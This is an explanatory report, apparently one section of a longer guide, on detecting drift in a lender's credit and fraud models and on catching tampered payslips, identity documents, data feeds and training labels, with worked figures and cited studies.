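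A late label may also describe conditions that no longer exist. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) measures this by dividing the label delay by the time the change takes. If a local employer lays off its staff over six months and the lender learns about defaults after 12 months, the ratio is 2. The paper classes that as unsafe because the relation between inputs and outcomes no longer holds by the time the labels arrive. With the same delay, a slowdown spread over four years gives a ratio of 0.25, which the paper classes as safe.

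### What the lender can see at each point

| Time after the decision | Signal | Example at the lender | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | Data quality | Missing, impossible or out-of-date values | Plausible values that are wrong |
| Days | Distributions of inputs and scores | More applicants in the riskiest score band | A change in how often similar borrowers default |
| One to three months | Early arrears and complaints | Missed first payments | Borrowers who get into trouble later |
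| About 12 months | Defaults | More than 350 among 6,000 loans | What declined applicants would have done |

Data quality checks are the fastest because they need only the application itself. After the switch from monthly to yearly income described in the first section, a monthly income of $3,200 appears as $38,400. A rule that holds back any application listing a monthly income above $25,000 would catch most of these errors. The lender gets an application about every four minutes, so the rule would start catching them within minutes of the change.

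Early arrears are the first direct evidence of how borrowers behave. Suppose that 2% of the lender's 6,000 new borrowers each month, or 120, usually miss a payment in their first three months. The standard deviation is √(6,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 11, so a limit three standard deviations above normal is about 152. If arrears rise in proportion to the defaults in the January example, about 180 borrowers will miss a payment. That is above the limit, so the lender will have a warning by the end of April instead of the following January.

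Early arrears are a useful warning only while they stay linked to eventual defaults. If the lender lets new customers skip their first payment, early arrears will fall even if the loans are no better. The paper *Mind the Gap* describes the same compromise in Meta's systems for predicting nonpayment. Training the models on early signals instead of final outcomes made the training data more current but added errors wherever the early signal was wrong. In a test on live traffic, the change produced a statistically significant rise in revenue.

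Complaints can reveal that a lender is wrongly declining good applicants, which arrears cannot show because those applicants have no loan to fall behind on. But a borrower who has just received a loan he can't afford has little reason to complain yet, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that the lender is approving the right people.

### Changed inputs and changed relationships

Statisticians distinguish several kinds of drift. The advertising campaign in the first section causes input drift, also called covariate drift, in which the mix of applicants changes but similar applicants behave as before. The closure of the large employer causes concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. In label shift, the share of each outcome changes but the people within each outcome group look the same as before, as when a fraud gang doubles its attacks without changing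 its methods.

Input drift is easy to detect but often harmless. If the model already scores younger people correctly, its predictions will stay accurate even though the lender approves more or fewer applicants. Concept drift is harder to detect and does more damage. When the employer closes, the applicants' recorded incomes, debts and credit histories may look the same as last year's for some time, so charts of the model's inputs and scores stay flat.

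A better monitor of the inputs could not detect a difference in default rates when the inputs are the same. Suppose applicants in two towns have identical records, but 6% default in one town and 9% in the other. Until somebody misses a payment, the lender has the same data from both. Any method that uses only those data must estimate the same default rate for both towns, so it must be wrong about at least one.

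Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, shows that monitoring a model's inputs and outputs can miss a change in outcomes. He used 590,540 real online payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. He trained a simple model on the first 30 days, then monitored 52 inputs and the model's scores and uncertainty over the next five months. When he added random noise to three inputs, the monitors reacted in every period. He then left the inputs unchanged and relabelled more and more frauds as genuine, until the recorded fraud rate had fallen to 0.2%. The monitors gave exactly the same readings as on the original data.

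The second result was inevitable, since neither the inputs nor the model had changed. The perfect detection rate in the first test is also less impressive than it sounds, because Solozobov counted a detection when the monitoring score differed from the score for the same month without added noise. A live firm has no noise-free copy of the month to compare with.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) found that monitoring a model's inputs can miss worsening predictions, though its simulation used mental-health data. The share of the model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, while monitors on 22 inputs gave no reliable warning. A check on outcomes would have caught the fall quickly if the outcomes had been available immediately, but with realistic delays of months to years, it never raised an alarm during the simulated period.

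Once some outcomes are in, a firm can separate the two kinds of drift. Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, suggest matching each new case with the most similar old one and comparing the model's errors on the two sets. Suppose the lender matches 2,000 new loans to 2,000 old ones, and the model predicted 120 defaults in each set. If 120 of the old borrowers defaulted but 180 of the new ones did, the relation between borrowers' data and default has probably changed, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 60. If both sets had about 120 defaults while the lender's overall default rate rose, the cause would be a riskier mix of applicants. The method can be misled when the two sets differ in something the lender doesn't record, such as the borrower's employer.

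### The population stability index

Banks commonly measure input drift with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the live distribution of a score or input with a reference distribution, usually from when the firm built the model. The firm divides the values into bins and calculates

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

where a is the live share of cases in a bin, e is the reference share, and Σ means adding up the results for all the bins. Suppose the lender sets four score bands so that each held 25% of applicants when it built the model.

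| Score band | e | a | a − e | ln(a / e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.0112 |
| Fairly low risk | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.03 | −0.128 | 0.0038 |
| Fairly high risk | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.0004 |
| Highest risk | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.247 | 0.0173 |

The products add up to a PSI of about 0.033. A PSI below 0.1 is customarily taken to mean no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. Du Pisanie and colleagues trace these limits to a book by Lewis. Under them, the lender would do nothing, even though monthly applicants in its riskiest band have risen from 2,500 to 3,200.

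These limits don't depend on the number of cases. Even if nothing has changed, the PSI will be above zero because random samples differ. Its average will be roughly (1/n + 1/m) × (B − 1), where n and m are the sizes of the two samples and B is the number of bins. With ten bins and 200 cases in each sample, the average is 0.09, and the PSI exceeds 0.1 by chance about 35% of the time. A firm that checked such a small product monthly would expect about four false alarms a year. If the reference sample were very large and only the live sample had 200 cases, the PSI would exceed 0.1 by chance only about 2% of the time.

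The limits can be too loose for large samples. If the lender compares 10,000 applications with a reference sample of 10,000 in four bins, chance produces a PSI above 0.0016 only 5% of the time. The PSI of 0.033 in the example is about 20 times that, so the change is almost certainly real.

Du Pisanie and colleagues describe how to calculate a PSI limit for a given sample size. The firm draws a random sample from the reference distribution, equal in size to the live sample, and computes its PSI. It repeats this 10,000 times, sorts the results from lowest to highest, and uses the 9,500th as its limit. If the distribution hasn't changed, PSI will exceed this limit by chance about 5% of the time. If the reference shares also come from a small sample, the firm should draw both samples at random each time.

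Statistical significance is a poor guide to whether a change matters. In the paper's example, the share of men among 100,000 customers goes from 50% to 50.5%. Few lenders would act on that, but a standard test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a p-value of 0.15%. The paper suggests measuring the overlap between the two distributions by adding up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. For the lender's score bands, the overlap is 20 + 22 + 25 + 25 = 92%, which a manager can understand without knowing about logarithms.

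PSI also doesn't show whether scores have shifted towards higher or lower risk. If the live shares in the table were reversed, with 32% in the lowest-risk band and 20% in the highest, the PSI would still be 0.033. It doesn't identify the cause of a shift either. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a new credit provider that checks everyone's credit file for marketing purposes. Every customer then has one more credit enquiry on record, and a model that treats enquiries as a warning sign will rate them all as riskier, although their actual risk is the same. PSI also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in only one of the two distributions being compared.

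### Repeated checks without repeated false alarms

The lender wants to check its figures every day, but each check is another chance of a false alarm. If it ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on each day's new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days would be 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%. A sequential test limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however often the lender checks.

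One kind of sequential test works like a series of bets. The lender starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that early arrears have risen from 2% to 3%. Each time a loan passes its three-month mark, the lender multiplies its money by the probability of the result at the 3% rate divided by its probability at the 2% rate:

- If the borrower missed a payment, it multiplies by 0.03 / 0.02 = 1.5.
- If the borrower paid on time, it multiplies by 0.97 / 0.98, or about 0.99.

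If the rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 1.5 + 0.98 × (0.97 / 0.98) = 1, so the bet is fair. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 with fair bets is at most 1 in 20. The lender can therefore check after every loan, for as long as it likes, and raise an alarm at $20. If the rate stays at 2%, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

If arrears have risen to 3%, the money reaches $20 after about 1,350 loans on average. About 200 loans pass their three-month mark each day, so this takes about a week. Raising the limit to $100 cuts the chance of a false alarm to 1%, but the test then takes about 2,080 loans, or ten days. In the January example, the lender could have its warning in the second week of April, before the rest of January's loans reach three months.

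Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If arrears rise only to 2.5%, the same bet needs more than 20,000 loans on average, which would take over three months. A bet designed for 2.5% would need about 5,100 loans but would be slower to detect a rise to 3%, so the lender has to decide which size of change it most needs to catch.

The bet also loses money while conditions are normal. After a month without change, the $1 would typically have shrunk to about a thousandth of a cent, so a later rise in arrears would take almost four weeks longer to detect. A common remedy, called CUSUM, resets the money to $1 whenever it falls below that. A test that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm, so the lender gives up the 5% guarantee and chooses a limit that makes false alarms acceptably rare, such as one every two years.

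All these figures depend on 2% being the right baseline. If more borrowers miss payments after Christmas every year, the test will raise an alarm each winter unless the lender uses a separate baseline for those months.

A firm that has no outcomes yet can run a sequential test on inputs or scores. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that such a test can detect more than input drift if the firm makes assumptions.

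### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

The simplest assumption is that the model's probabilities are still correct. Suppose a bank's fraud model blocks 1,000 payments with an average fraud probability of 70%. The bank can expect about 700 to be fraudulent and 300 to be genuine. If the average falls to 60% for the 1,000 payments blocked the next week, the bank can estimate that wrongly blocked payments have risen to 400, before any customer complains. This method, called confidence-based performance estimation, works well under input drift.

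Estimates based on the model's own scores fail under concept drift. If fraudsters copy the habits of honest customers so well that only half of 1,000 payments scored at 70% are fraudulent, the bank will still estimate 700 frauds when there are 500. Solozobov points out that the estimates depend on the scores matching actual fraud rates, which concept drift disrupts, and that they usually make the model look better than it is.

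Another approach assumes label shift, meaning that the share of fraudulent payments changes but fraudulent and genuine payments each look the same as before. Suppose a model flags 80% of fraudulent payments and 5% of genuine ones. When 2% of payments are fraudulent, it flags 0.8 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.5% of all payments. If it begins to flag 8%, the bank can calculate that the share of fraud has risen to (8 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 4%. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) develops a sequential test for detecting such a change. The bank's estimate will be too low if fraudsters have also learned to evade the model. If the model now catches only 60% of fraudulent payments and the true share of fraud is 4%, it flags 7.2% of all payments, and the bank estimates the share at 2.9%.

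A firm can also train a second model to predict when the first will be wrong. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), by researchers at JPMorgan, runs a sequential test on estimated errors instead of real ones and calibrates the alarm threshold to allow for mistakes in the estimates. The paper reports good control of false alarms on real datasets. The method aims to ignore harmless drift, which a PSI alarm cannot do, but it depends on the first model's errors continuing to follow the pattern the second model learned.

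When these assumptions look doubtful, a firm can sometimes pay for early labels. Suppose the bank phones a random 200 of the customers whose payments it blocked and finds that 70% of the payments were fraudulent. The margin of error is about plus or minus 6 percentage points. Missed fraud is much harder to measure by phoning customers. In one of the Mastercard datasets, 0.42% of approved transactions were fraudulent, so 200 random calls would find fewer than one case of fraud on average. The lender can't get early labels this way, because phoning borrowers won't reveal which of them will default.

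### Evidence from card fraud and consumer loans

Sethi and colleagues tested an error-predicting model on two sets of Mastercard data, each covering nine months. One had more than 3 million transactions a month and the other about 5 million active accounts. They trained a fraud model on the first two months and the error-predicting model on the third, then followed both through the remaining six. Their method raised an alarm in the fourth test month on both datasets. Methods that tracked input distributions or the fraud model's own confidence didn't raise one until the fifth or sixth.

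The estimates were right about the direction of change but less reliable about its size. In the transaction data, the share of fraud value that the model caught fell by 55.6% over the six months, compared with an estimated 34.1%. In the account data, it fell by 32.4%, compared with an estimated 51.3%. The estimates were closer for false positives, which are honest customers flagged as fraudulent. In the transaction data, false positives rose by 201%, compared with an estimated 170%.

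The one-month lead warrants caution. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for its alerts, and a method that raises alarms readily will tend to be early. Its formula for the share of fraud value caught also divides by the total value of actual fraud, which a firm doesn't know until the labels arrive. If labels took six months, those for the third month would arrive in the ninth, two months after the alarm that depends on them. The late alarms from the input tests are also odd, because such tests usually react to trivial changes when there are millions of transactions.

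Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, studied consumer loans from the American online lender LendingClub. They fixed their thresholds in advance, trained three kinds of model on 134,804 loans from 2013, and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. They measured how well each model ranked borrowers by risk using AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

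The models ranked borrowers about as well as before. The best one scored 0.652 on 2013 loans it hadn't seen and 0.659 on the 2016 loans. But the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%, and the predicted probabilities were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. A lender that monitored only ranking would have missed this. If it used a fixed cut-off, such as declining everyone with a predicted default risk above 10%, it would have approved riskier borrowers than it intended. Adjusting all the scores by a single constant removed most of the error, but the researchers chose the constant using the 2016 outcomes, which a lender would not have had at the time.

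The cause of the rise is unclear. The dataset leaves out loans that were still running when the records ended. If many of the 2016 loans were unfinished by then, early defaults would be overrepresented among the 2016 loans in the dataset. The same mistake is easy to make in ordinary monitoring, so the lender should compare loans at the same age, such as arrears on loans issued this January and last January, each measured three months after issue.

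Even with the outcomes, a firm may not notice concept drift. Shoeibi and colleagues altered some of the 2016 outcomes to see whether their checks would react. Changing 1.5% or 4.6% of the outcomes produced no clear signal, and changing 9.2% produced one with only one of the three kinds of model.

Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared updating a lender's model every year with updating it only when monitoring shows a need. Using 1.35 million LendingClub loans, they report that selective updates cost about 73% less than yearly retraining, with a modest loss in ranking accuracy. They set the costs themselves, counting one retraining as five recalibrations. They also derived their thresholds from the same years they tested on and assumed that each year's outcomes were known by the next, although many LendingClub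 loans ran for three or five years. The study supports combining drift measures with accuracy measures, but the saving in practice could be much smaller.

### Results by customer group and product

A serious problem in one group can barely change the overall figure. Suppose 300 of the lender's 6,000 monthly borrowers are seasonal workers, and their default rate doubles from 5% to 10%. Total defaults rise from 300 to 315, far below the limit of 350. If the lender checks seasonal workers separately, it expects 15 defaults a month at the old rate, with a standard deviation of about 4, so a limit of 26 is reasonable. At the new rate, defaults would average 30 a month and exceed that limit in about three months out of four.

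Changes can also cancel each other out. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that if one input moves applicants towards lower risk and another towards higher risk, the average predicted default rate may stay the same. An analyst who looks only at the average will then wrongly conclude that the population is stable. Concept drift may also affect only part of the customer base, so Sudjianto and Zhang recommend tracking errors separately in each segment.

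Splitting default rates by product also keeps a lender from concluding that its products have become riskier when only the mix has changed. In the LendingClub data for 2013, 16.4% of debt-consolidation loans defaulted, compared with 13.2% of credit-card loans. If a lender with equal numbers of each moved to 80% debt consolidation, its overall default rate would rise from 14.8% to 15.7% even if neither product had become riskier.

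Results are less certain for smaller groups. Suppose 60 of the monthly borrowers are farmers. The lender expects three of them to default, and a limit set three standard deviations higher would be eight. If the farmers' default rate doubles to 10%, a monthly check has only about a 14% chance of detecting the change. Pooling a year's 720 farmers would make detection almost certain, but the lender would have to collect a year of loans and then wait for their outcomes. It could instead combine farmers with other borrowers who have irregular incomes, but this might hide a problem that affects only farmers.

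The precision of measures such as AUROC depends more on the number of defaults than on the number of loans. In the study by Shoeibi and colleagues, the 95% margin of error was about 0.002 for the 2016 loans, with roughly 68,000 defaults, and about 0.009 for the 2013 test loans, with about 4,200. About sixteen times as many defaults made the estimate about four times as precise. By the same rule, the lender's 300 defaults a month would give a margin of about 0.03, so its monthly AUROC could easily move from 0.65 to 0.67 by chance.

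Checking many groups also produces more false alarms. Twenty groups checked monthly at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 12 a year. Testing each group at 0.25% would cut the chance of any false alarm in a given month to about 5%, but the lender would miss more real problems, especially in the smallest groups. It could use this strict limit for automatic restrictions and have a person review a sample of files when a group exceeds a looser limit. For the 60 farmers, reading the files may reveal a fault, such as the filler value for months without income, long before the default figures do.

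## How can tampered applications, documents and data feeds be detected?

The methods in the previous section detect changes in genuine data. To catch an edited payslip, a lender has to check the inputs themselves. No single check catches every kind of tampering, so firms use several in sequence.

### Who can alter what

Input tampering means deliberately altering the data, documents or settings a system reads in order to change its decision. What people can alter depends on their position.

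| Who | What they can alter | What they usually cannot alter |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Stated income, payslips, bank statements, identity photos | The credit bureau's file, the employer's payroll records |
| Trader or publisher | Orders on an exchange, news stories and posts that trading software reads | Trades between other people, reports by other publishers |
| Data supplier | Prices, company accounts, credit files | The same data from a competing supplier |
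| Insider | Features, training labels, cut-offs, model settings | Logs and backups that another team controls |

Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, makes a similar distinction for credit and fraud models. Customers can often influence their self-reported income, repayment amounts and number of transactions, but not their date of birth or the age of their account. An identity thief, however, can supply someone else's date of birth.

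Traders can mislead a firm's trading software without touching its computers by placing deceptive orders in the order book, an exchange's list of current offers to buy and sell. For example, a trader who wants to sell at a high price might place large buy orders that he intends to cancel, so that the software reacts to demand that doesn't exist. This is called spoofing, and it is illegal in the United States. A firm can look for it by measuring how often traders cancel large orders just before they would have been filled.

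False news can have the same effect. In April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and American shares lost about $136 billion in value for a few minutes. The account was genuine, so checking the source would not have exposed the false report. A trading system that waited for a second news agency to confirm the story would not have sold.

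### Lying, gaming and adversarial examples

An applicant who reports an income of $2,000 as $3,200 is lying about a fact that matters, and the lender can detect the lie by verifying the income.

People can game a known rule without falsifying any data. Card companies typically report balances to credit bureaus once a month. A borrower who knows the date can pay off her card the day before and borrow again the day after, and her file will accurately show a balance of zero. Verifying the data doesn't help, so the lender has to change what it measures, for example by using her average balance over six months.

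An adversarial example exploits the way a particular model calculates. Suppose the lender's decision trees split at 24 months in a job, so that the estimated chance of default falls from 11% at 23 months to 9% at 24, even though one more month doesn't make anyone that much safer. An applicant who has found the split claims 24 months instead of 23. She is also lying, but a human reviewer would ignore such a small difference. The lender can respond by smoothing out the jump as well as by verifying the date.

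### Signatures, hashes and independent sources

The altered payslip from the first section shows $3,200 a month for an applicant who earns $2,000. The first of several checks it must pass is a provenance check, which tests where data came from and whether anyone has altered it since.

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 64 characters, and changing one digit in the file gives a completely different code. To sign a payslip digitally, the payroll company combines the hash with a key that only it holds. The lender can then check the signature with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has edited the file since it was signed.

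A digital signature proves only who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. A fake company can sign a false payslip, and a photograph of a signed payslip doesn't carry the signature. In this case the payroll company doesn't sign its payslips, so the lender learns nothing from checking for a signature.

Issuers could also hide a watermark in the image that would survive copying and show which part someone has altered. *VeriOrigin* (2026) tested this on 100 document pages in which the forged area typically covered 0.8% of the page. It measured accuracy by F1, which equals 1 when the software marks the whole altered area and nothing else. The method scored 0.955 on clean images, but only 0.319 after JPEG compression at quality 90, a mild setting. Phones and upload forms routinely compress images, so the method isn't yet reliable for ordinary applications. It would also need the payroll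 company's cooperation.

Comparing the document with an independent source is more useful. If deductions take 20% of pay, the forged payslip shows take-home pay of $2,560, but the applicant's bank, which shares her transactions with her consent, shows salary deposits of $1,600. The gap is 38% of the claimed amount, far above the lender's 10% limit, so the lender detects the forgery.

Honest applicants can fail this check too, because of unpaid leave, a second job paid into another account or a new employer. The check is also not independent if the applicant controls both sources. A bank statement that she uploads might be another forgery, and a call to the employer is useless if the lender takes the phone number from the payslip.

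A firm can also check data feeds against each other. If one supplier prices a bond at $98 and another at $103, when they normally agree to within 20 cents, the firm should stop using both prices until it knows which is wrong. With a third supplier's price, it can usually tell at once. But if all three suppliers buy their data from the same exchange, an error there will appear in all three prices, and comparing them won't reveal it.

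### Constraints, links and unusual cases

Suppose the applicant doesn't let the lender see her bank account. It then has to examine the documents more closely.

Software can instantly check whether the figures on a payslip add up. If an applicant changed only the gross pay, to $3,200, then subtracting the $400 in deductions would give $2,800, not the $1,600 printed at the bottom. It can also test whether the total for the year equals the sum of the months. But passing these checks proves little, because a careful forger corrects every figure. Zeng and colleagues note that researchers have built attacks on company accounts that keep all the accounting relations intact.

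Identifiers such as account numbers and tax numbers should also match across documents, but people are surprisingly bad at checking this. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) took 47 genuine payslips, statements and tax forms from one person and had AI agents turn them into three forged sets, each with a different invented identity. The researchers deliberately kept the mismatched numbers that the editing left in many files. Three people with experience reviewing loan files each examined one set without knowing it was forged.

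Only 14 of the reviewers' 132 judgements (10.6%) contained a concern that traced to an actual edit, and all 14 were about mismatched identifiers. The reviewers noticed the contradiction in 9 of the 23 cases where a file contradicted itself, and in 5 of the 78 where the contradiction appeared only between two files. They also complained that some pages looked cropped or inconsistent, but the genuine originals looked the same.

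The study used only three freelancers, paid $25 or $30 each, had no genuine files for comparison, and comes from a company that sells fraud detection. The researchers also left all amounts unchanged, so the study did not test whether reviewers could catch bad arithmetic. Still, the reviewers mostly failed at comparing numbers between files, which software does almost perfectly. The lender's software finds nothing, though, because the applicant changed her pay but not her name or account number.

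The next check looks for links between applications. Suppose her payslip names a bakery with 12 employees, and 14 people claiming to work there apply in the same month. Each payslip may look perfect, but together they show that somebody is selling a template. Shared phones, devices and payout accounts can also reveal linked applications. This check can catch organised fraud, but it misses anyone who acts alone. It also links honest people, such as relatives at one address or customers of the same loan broker. This applicant made her own forgery, so the lender finds no link.

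An anomaly detector measures how unusual an application is without needing examples of fraud. The simplest kind compares one figure with its normal range. If shop assistants in the town earn $2,300 on average with a standard deviation of $400, a claimed income of $3,200 is 2.25 standard deviations above average. About 1.2% of honest shop assistants would earn at least that much if their incomes followed a bell curve. An isolation forest, a more complex detector, repeatedly splits the data at random points and counts how many splits it takes to separate each application from all the others. Unusual applications usually take fewer splits.

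The applicant might therefore get a second look, but she would have passed if she had claimed $2,700. The farmer from the first section, who has no income for eleven months of the year, would fail almost every time. An anomaly detector flags unusual people, so it can miss the many forgers who take care to look ordinary.

### Synthetic documents and faces

Generative AI can produce a whole payslip or identity card, and vendors sell detectors that look for traces of AI generation. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six such detectors on photographs of receipts, tickets and other documents and on AI-generated copies of them. With each detector set to pass 95% of the genuine images, the best caught 59% of the AI-generated documents and the worst caught 5%. The stronger detectors did better on ordinary photographs that were AI-generated in the same way.

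One reason is that documents are mostly blank. Many detectors examine only the centre of an image, while the traces tend to appear around dense text. Training on documents only partly closed the gap. In our example, such a detector would check for the wrong thing, because the applicant typed new digits into a genuine file with ordinary software.

Identity document verification is a separate market with its own tests. The FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025), an industry standard, defines two error rates. The false accept rate is the share of fraudulent documents that a system confirms as genuine, and the false reject rate is the share of genuine documents that it rejects.

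In 2025, the US Department of Homeland Security measured how often seven products refused genuine documents and how often they accepted fakes, using licences from Maryland and California and fakes from its own investigators' laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven accepted too many fakes to meet the department's threshold. One product refused only 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Another refused more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the fakes. Only one did well on both measures. The test covered documents from just two states, so the rates may not hold elsewhere, but a lender shouldn't rely on a vendor's own figures.

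Tests of face images went somewhat better. A liveness check tries to confirm that the camera is seeing a real person, not a photo, mask or screen. Active checks ask the person to do something, such as turn their head, while passive checks only analyse the image. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, only one of the 12 passive products met the department's threshold for stopping attacks. It let through 1.7% of attacks and wrongly refused fewer than 0.5% of real users. One of the six active products let through no attacks but narrowly exceeded the 5% limit for refusing real users.

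A liveness check can also fail if someone bypasses the camera and feeds a fake video into the app, so the app needs to confirm that the images come from the phone's camera. The check also can't establish that the person named on the card exists. Some fraudsters combine real and invented details into a synthetic identity, then pass the check with their own face. A record held by the issuer is stronger evidence. American lenders can ask the Social Security Administration, with the customer's consent, whether a name, Social Security number and date of birth match.

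### Logs of repeated attempts

The lender's logs include a declined application from the day before, with the same name and phone number but a stated income of $2,400. A rule that flags any applicant whose stated income rises by more than 10% within 30 days would stop the second application.

A series of applications that differ in only one field suggests that somebody is looking for the approval cut-off. Honest people also reapply after correcting a typing error, so the lender should ask for an explanation before refusing. This check misses people who spread their attempts over several names and devices, and attackers who build their own imitation of the model and experiment on it. Zeng and colleagues list the use of an imitation model as a separate type of attack.

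The lender could make probing harder by revealing less, for example by never showing applicants their exact score, but American law entitles declined applicants to the main reasons for the refusal. An applicant who learns that their debts were too high relative to their income can use that information to improve their finances or to falsify their next application. The lender therefore still has to verify incomes.

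### How common tampering is

Official figures on altered documents are scarce, and most numbers come from fraud databases and credit bureaus. In Britain, member firms of Cifas, a non-profit fraud prevention service, file their cases in a shared database. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports more than 220,000 cases in the first half of 2026, a record for that period. Identity fraud, the use of another person's details, accounted for nearly 130,000 of them.

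False applications, in which genuine customers give false information about themselves, are much rarer. Mortgage Soup's *Mortgage fraud rises across every category* (2026), using the same data, reports that they fell by 26% to 6,368, although false loan applications rose by 33% to 895. Cifas members were still finding false wage slips and bank statements.

These figures count only the cases that firms detected and filed, so fewer cases could mean that there was less forgery or that forgeries were harder to detect. The same doubt applies to synthetic identities. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026) notes that filings for "false identity" fell by 35%, even as Cifas reported growing concern about synthetic identities. Impersonation using the victim's real address rose by 12%.

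Credit bureaus publish fraud rates, but they also sell fraud detection. Equifax Canada put attempted fraud in banking and deposits at 1% in the last quarter of 2025, with 0.32% from people using someone else's identity and 0.68% from people using their own. Among people using their own identity, the share of attempts involving falsified financial information rose from 1.5% to 21% in a year, which would still be only about 14 cases in 10,000.

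Experian's *Application fraud trends* attributes 71% of confirmed British application fraud in 2025 to identity-based attacks. Checking incomes does little against these attacks, because the victim's employer will truthfully confirm her salary. The lender has to verify that the applicant is the person named on the payslip.

### Why most alarms are false

A good detector can produce mostly false alarms when tampering is rare. Suppose 100 of the lender's 10,000 monthly applications contain a tampered document, and a detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 2% of honest ones:

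- It flags 90 of the 100 tampered applications.
- It also flags 198 of the 9,900 honest ones.
- Of the 288 alarms, 90 are right, or 31%.

If the lender automatically declined everybody on the list, it would turn away 198 honest people to stop 90 dishonest ones. An alarm should therefore lead to another check. Staff would need 72 hours a month to review the 288 cases at 15 minutes each.

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common tampering is. At the rate implied by Equifax Canada's figures for falsified financial information, the same detector would catch about 13 cases and raise about 200 false alarms, so only 6% of its alarms would be correct. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) classes 8.3% of attempts to open an account in 2025 as suspected fraud. At that rate, about 80% of alarms would be correct. The detector's accuracy matters just as much. The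 best detector in the study by Fu and colleagues, at its 5% false-alarm rate, would flag 59 of 100 tampered applications, along with 495 honest ones.

Suppose the lender then sends the 288 flagged applications to a second, independent check, such as a call to the employer's payroll department. If this check catches 80% of tampered applications and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, 72 tampered and about 10 honest applications fail both checks. The share of alarms that are correct rises from 31% to 88%, but 28 of the 100 tampered applications now get through, up from 10.

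The lender could instead act when either check raises an alarm. It would catch 98 forgeries but also flag about 683 honest applicants, so only one flagged application in eight would be forged. This might suit a large business loan, where one forgery is very expensive. For loans of $5,000, it is more sensible to refuse only when both checks raise an alarm.

The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment* notes that error rates in an earlier government test varied significantly with the type of smartphone. If both of the lender's checks analyse photographs, an old phone may trigger false alarms in both. Suppose the second check wrongly flags half of the 198 honest applicants instead of 5%. Then 99 of them fail both checks, and only 42% of the remaining alarms are correct. The false alarms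 would also fall mainly on people who can't afford a newer phone. An image detector is therefore more useful when paired with a call to the payroll department than with a second image detector.

### How tampering can mislead the monitor

Tampering that grows slowly can escape a monitor that keeps updating its baseline. Suppose forged payslips raise the share of applicants claiming between $3,000 and $3,500 a month from 10% to 13% over a year, or a quarter of a percentage point each month. If the lender calculates the PSI for this band against the previous month, the shift adds only about 0.00007. With 10,000 applications in each month, chance alone produces a PSI above 0.0008 about 5% of the time, so the monthly comparison is nearly useless. The PSI against the original reference is about 0.009 after a year, more than ten times the 0.0008 threshold.

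The lender should therefore keep a fixed reference alongside the moving one, and replace the fixed one only after verifying a sample of recent applications. Criminals also take over accounts by altering the details gradually to avoid detection, according to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026). An alert for any single large change would miss these alterations, but one that adds up all changes over 90 days might catch them.

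Wrong labels do more lasting damage. Suppose the lender's overworked investigators mark 40 of the 90 forged payslips as genuine. The records now show 50 correct alarms out of 288, or 17%, although the detector has not changed. A manager who sees this may raise the threshold and let more forgeries through. If the 40 cases go into the training data, the next version of the detector learns to classify such payslips as genuine. Attackers can also add false records deliberately, and Zeng and colleagues describe attacks that spread them over several rounds of retraining.

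Solozobov's experiment showed that monitoring inputs and scores can't reveal corrupted labels. Early repayments can mislead too, because a fraud ring may make the first few payments on purpose. A cluster of borrowers who stop paying after the same number of instalments deserves investigation even when early arrears look normal.

The detector's own records also make it look better than it is. If the lender discovers tampering only through the detector's alarms, it counts every missed forgery as an honest application and calculates a catch rate of 100%. Verifying a random sample of applications, whether or not the detector flagged them, gives a fairer figure. With 200 checks a month, the lender would expect to find only two forgeries, and would find none about 13% of the time. Over a year it would expect to find 24. If the detector had flagged 18 of those, its true catch rate would be around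 75%, give or take 17 points. People whose performance is judged by the result should not do these checks.

### Two Sigma and tampering from inside

In the clearest recent case of tampering with a live financial model, the person accused was an employee of Two Sigma, a New York fund manager that uses models to forecast the prices of shares and other investments. In January 2025, Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million to settle SEC charges related to the case and to a separate breach of the rule protecting whistleblowers.

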